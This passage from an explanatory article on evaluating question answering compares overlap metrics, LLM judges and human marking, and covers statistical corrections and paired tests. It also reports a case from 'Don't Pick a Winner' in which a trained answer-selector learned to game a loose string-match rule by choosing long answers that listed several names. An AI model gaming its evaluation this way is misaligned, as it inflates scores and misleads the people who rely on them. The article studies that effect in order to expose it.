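On questions 9 and 10, the reference wording shifts toward the plain-text system's, and the ROUGE-L and BLEURT scores shift with it. Both references call one step "Formal Studying", which is closer to the plain-text system's "Formal Studies" than to the OPM system's "Effectiveness Validating". These are the only two printed questions on which the plain-text system scores higher than the OPM system on ROUGE-L (0.815 against 0.759, and 0.765 against 0.743) and BLEURT (0.705 against 0.634, and 0.589 against 0.500).

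Shared vocabulary seems to explain most of the OPM system's lead on the overlap scores. The system probably also makes fewer mistakes, but it's hard to say how many fewer from ten printed pairs and a judge that misses some mistakes. Someone who knows the subject could mark all 100 answers by content in a day or so, without knowing which system wrote which.

### People and models on FanOutQA

Zhu and colleagues give the same seven scores for people and for seven models. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are history as far as ability goes. They are still useful for comparing metrics, because the 14 volunteers answered some of the same questions. The table shows the volunteers and the two strongest models:

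| Who answered, and how | Loose | Strict | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, searching Wikipedia | 0.685 | 0.289 | 0.344 | 0.413 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4-turbo, from memory | 0.460 | 0.101 | 0.482 | 0.493 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4-turbo, searching Wikipedia | 0.470 | 0.109 | 0.356 | 0.487 | 0.262 |
| GPT-4-turbo, with the articles in its prompt | 0.628 | 0.192 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 0.413 |
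| Claude 2.1, from memory | 0.341 | 0.041 | 0.412 | 0.426 | 0.110 |
| Claude 2.1, searching Wikipedia | 0.471 | 0.086 | 0.295 | 0.485 | 0.218 |
| Claude 2.1, with the articles in its prompt | 0.653 | 0.215 | 0.423 | 0.508 | 0.470 |

People have higher loose and strict accuracy than any model in any setting. The judge also scores them above every model that, like them, had to search, and only Claude 2.1 with the articles in its prompt scores higher. On ROUGE-1, people come second to GPT-4-turbo among those that searched, and they trail several models that answered from memory, including GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 0.401 although the judge passed only 14.5% of its answers. On BLEURT, people score below every searching model except GPT-3.5-turbo. Judged by ROUGE-1 and BLEURT alone, these volunteers would seem rather poor at looking things up, although hand marking gave them 84.7%.

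Different instructions probably explain much of this. The volunteers were told that a person would judge their answers and that they didn't need to use full sentences or a particular format. The models were prompted to give only the answer, which is closer to how the references look. The human figures come from at most 140 answers, so the gap of 0.012 between people and GPT-4-turbo on ROUGE-1 means little, but the BLEURT gap of 0.074 is large for that score.

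The metrics also disagree about whether searching Wikipedia helped the models. Of the six models scored both from memory and with search, two improved with search on loose accuracy and none on any version of ROUGE. Three improved on strict accuracy, three on BLEURT and three on the judge, but not the same three each time. The conflict is clearest for Claude 2.1. The judge passed 21.8% of its answers with search and 11.0% without, but its ROUGE-1 fell from 0.412 to 0.295 with search. Zhu and colleagues observed that models often lost track of the question as retrieved passages filled their memory, and ended by summarising the last passage. Such summaries are long, which lowers their ROUGE.

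With the relevant articles in the prompt, Claude 2.1 ranks first of the seven models on loose accuracy, strict accuracy and the judge's score, where it leads GPT-4-turbo by almost 6 points. GPT-4-turbo ranks first on BLEURT and all three ROUGE scores, and leads Claude by 19 points on ROUGE-1. Missing content can't explain Claude's low ROUGE, because its answers contained slightly more of the reference strings. The most likely reason is that it wrote more around them. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the judge's higher score for Claude, since the judge was GPT-4.

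A single score doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers, and separating them can reverse a ranking. Without documents, GPT-4 declined to answer 44% of the questions and GPT-4-turbo 5%. Counting refusals as failures, the judge passed 14.9% of GPT-4's answers and 19.9% of GPT-4-turbo's. Among the questions each model did answer, the pass rates are about 27% and 21%, so GPT-4 ranks higher. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in models that handle both images and text, separately reports the share of questions a model attempts and its accuracy on those.

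### The same split with current models

Newer models have not made the problem go away. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *SimpleWikiSearch*, built a fixed offline copy of Wikipedia for testing systems that search. They scored each final answer with token F1 and with a judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which had instructions to accept a right answer inside a longer response. Three of their test sets, with 300 questions each, give three different pictures (all figures are percentages):

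| Model | 2Wiki, F1 | 2Wiki, judge | PopQA, F1 | PopQA, judge | FRAMES, F1 | FRAMES, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.3 | 89.7 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 46.2 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.3 | 90.7 | 53.1 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9 | 90.3 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

On 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the small open model leads the two commercial ones by about 15 points of F1, but the judge's scores differ by only two or three questions out of 300, so the models are tied on correctness. On PopQA, the small model is slightly ahead on F1 but nine points behind on the judge's score, so the two metrics rank the models in opposite order. On FRAMES, the commercial models score far higher on both metrics, and their lead is too large for a difference in style to hide.

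Xiong and Zhang attribute the split to longer or reworded answers. It persisted on PopQA even though every question there comes with at least one alternative answer.

Closely related systems can also rank differently under F1 and the judge. On all 7,405 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3.5-9B beats the smaller Qwen3.5-4B by 1.2 points on F1 but loses to it by 1.8 on the judge score. On the 12,576 questions of 2Wiki, the 9B model loses by 0.9 on F1 and wins by 1.5 on the judge score. With samples that large, chance in the choice of questions is a weak explanation for these reversals. The two metrics measure slightly different things, and which of two similar systems leads by a point or two can depend on the metric a paper reports.

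A judge score from one paper can't be compared directly with an F1 score from another. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports both for the same outputs on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and they differ by 27.5 points. A researcher who compared a new system's judge score with an older system's F1 could report an improvement of that size even if the new system were no better.

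### When one metric supplies the labels for another test

Disagreement between metrics can affect research that uses them only to decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines methods for detecting when a language model has made something up. Each method gives every answer a risk score, and researchers measure how often a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. Guessing would give 0.5. This measurement requires knowing which answers are wrong, and many studies have used ROUGE to decide.

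The study labelled the same answers twice, once as wrong if ROUGE-L was below 0.3 and once by the verdict of GPT-4o-mini. These are four detection methods on NQ-Open answers from the model Mistral-7B:

| Detection method | Score with ROUGE-L labels | Score with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

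The last-ranked method moves to first place. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were correct. eRank and Eigenscore correlate strongly with answer length (0.80 and 0.89), so they probably largely predicted which answers were too long to pass the ROUGE threshold. In another test, repeating an answer's sentences four times raised one detection score from 0.852 to 0.964.

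Three people then marked each of 200 of these answers. Of the answers that ROUGE labelled wrong, 40.1% were wrong, compared with 73.6% for the judge. Each metric identified 95.7% of the wrong answers. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both precision figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers, but the comparison between them should still hold.

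### When overlap is high and the judge says no

In most of the cases so far, a judge accepts answers that overlap metrics mark down. The reverse is rarer and usually happens when a rule gives credit if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, used such a rule, which has the "Not Tetris" problem of crediting an answer that rejects the reference. For the model with the longest answers, the researchers had an LLM read every answer in full, and for the others they searched for negations. They had also planned to use an LLM judge, but it missed the accuracy bar they had set in advance, so they kept the string rule as the main score. *MemLens* describes a related fault, in which the reference appears in passing in a model's printed working and string matching counts it as correct. The judge in *MemLens* was too lenient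 on answers of one to three words, and the researchers corrected for this.

Software can learn to exploit a rule like this. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a trained component chose among several candidate answers to each question. Its training labels and the evaluation used the same rule, which counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference name. The component learned to prefer long, sentence-like candidates that listed several names, one of which was often right. When the researchers switched to a strict rule, the system's score on one test set fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the other systems' scores moved by a few points. The exploit was also visible in answer length, since 435 of the answers that the loose rule had counted as correct were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a plain model without the component.

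The same study found a scoring error unrelated to wording. The prompt asked for possible answers in order of likelihood, separated by a vertical bar, and the scorer kept only the first. Llama-3.1-8B often wrote the name of a drug, then the bar, then the dose that the question had asked for, so the scorer discarded the dose and marked only the drug's name. Scoring the whole answer raised the model's score from 14.0 to 27.5. A judge that reads the same cut-off text will also mark the answer wrong, so agreement between the judge and the overlap score doesn't rule out this error, and someone has to check the raw output.

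Changing the judge prompt can also create or remove a disagreement. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* warns that a lenient prompt can reverse the ranking of systems on conversational questions, so it uses one strict judge.

The table lists the common patterns. Either a fault in the metric or a fault in the answers could explain most of them, and the last column gives a check that tells the two apart.

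| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| High judge, low overlap | Correct answers in other words or with explanations; or a judge that accepts incomplete or wrong answers | Have a person mark a sample of the answers that the judge passed and overlap failed, without seeing either score |
| High overlap, low judge | Answers that reject the reference, list several guesses or attach values to the wrong names; or a judge with a stricter rubric or mistaken parametric knowledge | Compare answer lengths across systems, search for negations, check each name with its value, then read the judge's stated reason |
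| High loose accuracy, low ROUGE | Extra words, which may be harmless explanation or rival answers; or the same words in another order | Report ROUGE precision and recall separately, as FanOutQA's scoring package does. High recall with low precision means extra words, and reading them shows which kind. If ROUGE-1 is high and only ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are low, the cause is order |
| High judge, low transparency recall | Right steps under other names; or missing steps that the judge did not require | Match the steps by meaning and count again. If recall rises, the cause was naming |
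| High transparency, low judge | Right names joined to the wrong states or in the wrong order; or an answer that the judge failed for its form | Check each process together with the states before and after it |
| One system low on every metric | Wrong answers; or refusals, or text that the scorer cut off | Count refusals, and compare the raw output with the text that the scorer received |

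## How should several scores be combined and reported?

Averaging several metrics gives one number that is easy to compare but hard to interpret. The scores are based on much of the same evidence and use different scales, so the average depends on how many metrics of each kind the researchers happened to include.

### Why an average misleads

Five of FanOutQA's seven scores measure word overlap, so an average of all seven gives overlap five-sevenths of the weight and the judge one-seventh. The Neuro-Conceptual AI study reports further redundant scores, because its loose accuracy determines its strict accuracy, and its transparency precision and recall determine its transparency F1.

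The extra weight can reverse a ranking. With the relevant articles in the prompt, Claude 2.1 beat GPT-4-turbo on FanOutQA's loose accuracy, strict accuracy and judge's score. Yet averaging those three scores with ROUGE-1 and BLEURT gives 0.454 for Claude and 0.486 for GPT-4-turbo, mainly because Claude's ROUGE-1 is lower. Adding ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L would count the same difference in wording two more times.

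BLEURT's averages differ so little between systems that they barely affect an overall average, whatever BLEURT's nominal weight. Putting every metric on a common scale, for instance by averaging ranks, fixes this but not the double counting.

Combining scores makes more sense when each one measures a different quality that an answer needs. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, multiply the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, so that a model can't score well by refusing to answer. One model was truthful 60.7% of the time and informative 91.8% of the time, for a product of 55.7%. The product equals the share of answers with both qualities only if the two are unrelated. Here, the actual share could be anywhere from 52.5% to 60.7%. Counting the answers that pass both tests would give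 that share directly.

### One primary metric, named in advance

Nguyen and colleagues name this product as their primary metric, so readers know which number the conclusion is based on. They repeat the comparison with a second judge from another company and report ROUGE-L and BERTScore as supplementary metrics.

Researchers should choose the headline metric before they see any scores. If a study compares two equally good systems on ten unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers that chance, but a researcher who picks the headline metric afterwards still has several chances to find a favourable one. Researchers should also fix the judge's model version and prompt, the text cleaning and any threshold in advance, since each can change the result.

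The primary metric should match the claim being made. For a claim about correct answers in free wording, the best choice is usually a judge that people have checked on the same kind of answers. For a claim about how much of a list a system finds, the string version of loose accuracy is more suitable because it gives partial credit. The other scores help with diagnosis by showing which answers someone should read.

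### Comparing two systems on the same questions

The Neuro-Conceptual AI study reports a P-value of 0.086 for the judge's verdicts (46 passes against 40). This fits an unpaired t-test, which treats the verdicts as two unrelated groups of 50. The gap of 0.12 in pass rate divided by its standard error of 0.069 is 1.74, which gives the published figure. But both systems answered the same 50 questions, so the verdicts are paired.

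McNemar's test compares paired verdicts, such as two systems' passes and failures on the same questions. It ignores every question on which both systems passed or both failed, and tests whether the remaining questions split between the systems more unevenly than chance would explain. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version of the test to compare two judge prompts on the same answers.

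Kang and colleagues don't report how the verdicts pair up, but the totals leave only five possibilities. The OPM system failed four questions, so the plain-text system can have been the only one to pass on at most four:

| Only the OPM system passed | Only the plain-text system passed | Exact McNemar P-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.180 |

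In the first row, six questions all favour the same system, so the P-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If the two systems' failures were unrelated, the plain-text system would be the only one to pass on about three questions, and the P-value would be near 0.15. If both systems failed the same hard questions, it would be closer to 0.03. The published figure could be too high or too low, and the range includes the conventional limit of 0.05. The paper could have resolved this uncertainty by reporting two more numbers.

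A larger test set would also help. With 100 questions and the same proportions, even the least favourable pairing (20 against 8) would give a P-value of 0.036. For scores with many possible values, such as ROUGE, the equivalent test is a paired t-test on the per-question differences.

Tests of this kind don't account for the judge's mistakes. They also can't show whether the result would hold for other subjects, because all 50 questions are about one seven-step process.

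### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If people have marked a sample of answers, their marks can correct a judge's pass rate. *Beyond Case Law* provides the necessary figures. Its questions are ones that members of the public sent to South Korea's fire agency, and its references are the agency's official replies. GPT-4o judged its own answers, and two of the researchers marked them independently, with a kappa of 0.88 between them:

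| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Two rates follow from the columns. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that the judge passes, which is 61.2 ÷ 72.0 = 0.85. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails, which is 27.1 ÷ 28.0 = 0.968. A judge's pass rate consists of the right answers it passes and the wrong answers it passes:

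- pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

- true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If this judge passes 50% of another system's answers, the estimate is (0.5 − 0.032) ÷ 0.818, or about 57%. The next table applies the formula to five models that answered with the correct legal documents in the prompt:

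| Model | Judge's pass rate | Corrected rate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 68.2% | 26.5 |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 47.3% | 53.9% | 38.5 |
| HyperCLOVA-1.5B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 18.0% | 39.0 |
| Exaone3.5-2.4B | 14.0% | 13.1% | 37.1 |

The correction raises pass rates above about 18%, because this judge mostly errs by rejecting right answers. Below that, wrong answers are so common that wrongly accepted answers outnumber wrongly rejected ones, and the correction lowers the rate. It can't change the order of the models, since it multiplies every gap between them by 1.22.

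That last property is also the main weakness. The formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every system, but the researchers marked only GPT-4o's answers. They report that the judge tended to reject answers that were more specific than a concise official reply, so its sensitivity probably depends on how a model writes. Suppose the judge passes 95% of a terse system's right answers and 75% of a wordy system's, with the same specificity for both. A 50% pass rate would then correspond to a true rate of 51% for the terse system and 65% for the wordy one. Qwen3-8B has the highest ROUGE-L in the table and a very low pass rate. It may give wrong answers in the official vocabulary, or the judge may reject right answers because of their style. A correction based on GPT-4o's answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

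Small samples also make the corrected figure uncertain. The paper doesn't report how many answers the researchers marked. If they marked 100, the specificity was estimated from 28 wrong answers, of which the judge accepted one, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to almost 1. The corrected figure for a 50% pass rate could then be anywhere from 48% to 59%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

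Some of the marks are debatable too. In the paper's example of a false acceptance, a military unit doesn't know when a building was approved for use. The official reply refers the unit to the Ministry of National Defense, while GPT-4o suggested asking the fire authorities. The main discussion treats the judge's acceptance of this imprecise answer as an error, but the note beside the example calls the advice functionally equivalent and correct. When only 0.9% of answers are false acceptances, a few disputed marks can change the specificity noticeably.

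### Choosing which answers people mark

The safest remedy for style-dependent errors is to mark a random sample of each system's own answers. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines such a sample with the judge's verdicts on all the other answers:

- estimate = judge's pass rate on the unmarked answers + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the marked ones

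Suppose the judge passes 50% of 2,000 answers that people haven't marked. On 200 other answers, chosen at random, the judge passes 100 and people pass 115. The human pass rate is 7.5 points higher, so the corrected estimate is 50 + 7.5 = 57.5%. If the judge wrongly failed 18 of the 200 and wrongly passed 3, the margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 7 points for the 200 human marks alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 390 human marks. A bad judge widens the margin but doesn't bias the estimate, provided that the 200 answers are a random sample.

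Another approach is to have people review the answers on which two metrics disagree, since at least one metric must be wrong. A random sample of the answers on which they agree also needs review, because both metrics can be wrong. A faulty reference answer distorts the scores of every metric that uses it, and an LLM judge and a loose word-overlap rule can both accept a plausible answer that leaves something out.

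Suppose a judge and a string rule score 1,000 answers. Both pass 500, both fail 300, and they disagree on 200. People mark all 200 disagreements and find 120 of the answers right. They also mark 50 answers from each of the other groups, and find that 49 of the 50 passed by both metrics are right, as are 10 of the 50 failed by both. The estimated number of right answers is then:

- 500 × 49/50 + 300 × 10/50 + 120 = 490 + 60 + 120 = 670, or 67%

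Trusting the metrics wherever they agreed would have given 62%. Pooling the 300 marked answers without weighting them would have given 60%, because answers on which the metrics disagreed make up two-thirds of the marked answers but only a fifth of all answers.

The markers should not know which system wrote an answer or how the metrics scored it. A second marker can mark just a subset of the answers. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, one marker marked all 900 answers and another independently marked 300, which was enough to estimate a kappa of 0.81.

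### Overlap scores as truth labels

Studies of hallucination detection, which looks for statements that a model has made up, often label an answer false if its overlap score is below a threshold. Valjakka and colleagues list the rules used in several well-known papers. One paper accepts an answer as true if its ROUGE-L exceeds 0.3, and others set the threshold at 0.5. Sometimes an answer can qualify on a semantic-similarity score instead.

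Extra words lower ROUGE-L, so these thresholds in effect limit answer length. For a two-word reference, a correct 12-word answer scores 0.29 and is labelled a "hallucination" under the 0.3 rule. Under the 0.5 rule, even a correct six-word answer fails.

Valjakka and colleagues describe this as a confusion between two criteria. An answer is *faithful to the reference* if the reference supports everything in it, and *factually correct* if it neither contradicts the reference nor makes a false specific claim. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore factually correct but not faithful. They found that automatic labels agreed with human marks for factual correctness much less than two people agreed with each other, and that many methods erred mostly in one direction. Rewriting a judge's prompt to ask for factual correctness instead of faithfulness improved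 agreement for most combinations of judge and answering model.

The choice of labels has large effects on published results. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a headline drop of 45.9% in one detection method's score when judge labels replaced ROUGE labels. That percentage is relative to the lower score, and the drop is 31.5% relative to the original score. The effect also depended on which model wrote the answers. Averaged over three datasets, all six detection methods scored lower with judge labels on Mistral's answers, but three scored higher on Llama's. Putting five example answers in the prompt, which teaches a model the format of the references, reduced the gap between ROUGE-based and judge-based scores in most cases.

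Recent papers still use thresholded labels, though often only as a robustness check. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, compare their detector, ARS, with two earlier ones, TSV and G-Detector. The table gives scores on TruthfulQA answers from one model, where guessing would score 50:

| Source of the truth labels | TSV | G-Detector | ARS |
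|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Qwen3-32B) | 69.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| Judge (a DeepSeek model) | 72.6 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 91.3 | 82.0 | 94.2 |
| BLEURT | 92.9 | 73.1 | 93.8 |

Zhang and colleagues' method comes first in all four rows, and they conclude that it remains effective under every labelling. But its lead over TSV falls from 11.4 points with the main judge's labels to 0.8 with BLEURT's, and on a set of maths problems TSV is slightly ahead with the BLEURT labels. All three detectors use a model's internal state, which probably carries information about the length and form of the answer. Labels that depend on length and form would then be easier to predict than labels that depend on truth.

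Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, ran a similar check and got similar results. A rival detector called RACE scored 85.8 on TruthfulQA with labels from ROUGE-L and 65.2 with labels from a judge. On maths, ARS beat RACE by 4.4 points under ROUGE-L labels but trailed it by 3.5 under the judge's. Scores from different label sources therefore shouldn't be compared, and a detector's high score under ROUGE labels is weak evidence that it detects falsehood.

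Researchers who choose a threshold using human-marked answers should test it on different marked answers. Valjakka and colleagues split their marked answers into three parts, chose the threshold on two and tested it on the third, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. They also report how well the best single threshold performs on all the answers at once, but only as an optimistic upper limit.

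### A current example

*EmbGen* follows much of this advice. It compares ways of generating training data for a small model, and reports the overlap scores BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR separately from an LLM judge's verdicts. It names the software used for the overlap scores and states that the ROUGE scorer strips word endings. The judge is GPT-5, and a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the two new sets of test questions.

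The judge rates each answer as strong, adequate or weak on factual accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. An answer counts as correct only if its factual accuracy is strong and its completeness is at least adequate. The judge grades each answer ten times, and the result is in effect a majority vote. Repetition reduces random variation but can't remove an error the judge makes every time.

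Results on Wikitext-10, a set of ten unrelated articles, show the advantage of a stated rule over an average. With ratings coded from 1 to 3, the untrained model averaged 1.84 over the four qualities, and a model trained with EntiGraph, an earlier method, averaged 1.47. But under the rule, the untrained model got none of the 250 questions right, and the EntiGraph model got five. The untrained model's average was higher mainly because it writes clearly and stays on topic.

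The paper's main claim, that EmbGen improved accuracy on Wikitext-10 by 88.9% over the best rival at the larger of two training sizes, rests on 17 correct answers against 9. An exact McNemar test could give a p-value anywhere from 0.008 to 0.17, depending on how many questions both methods answered correctly. The 17 is also the best result from six EmbGen configurations, which the researchers compared on the same test. The default configuration got 9 right, the same as the rival. Choosing the configuration on separate questions would have avoided this problem, and a human check of the judge, which the researchers recommend, would have shown whether its errors are large enough to matter at such low scores.
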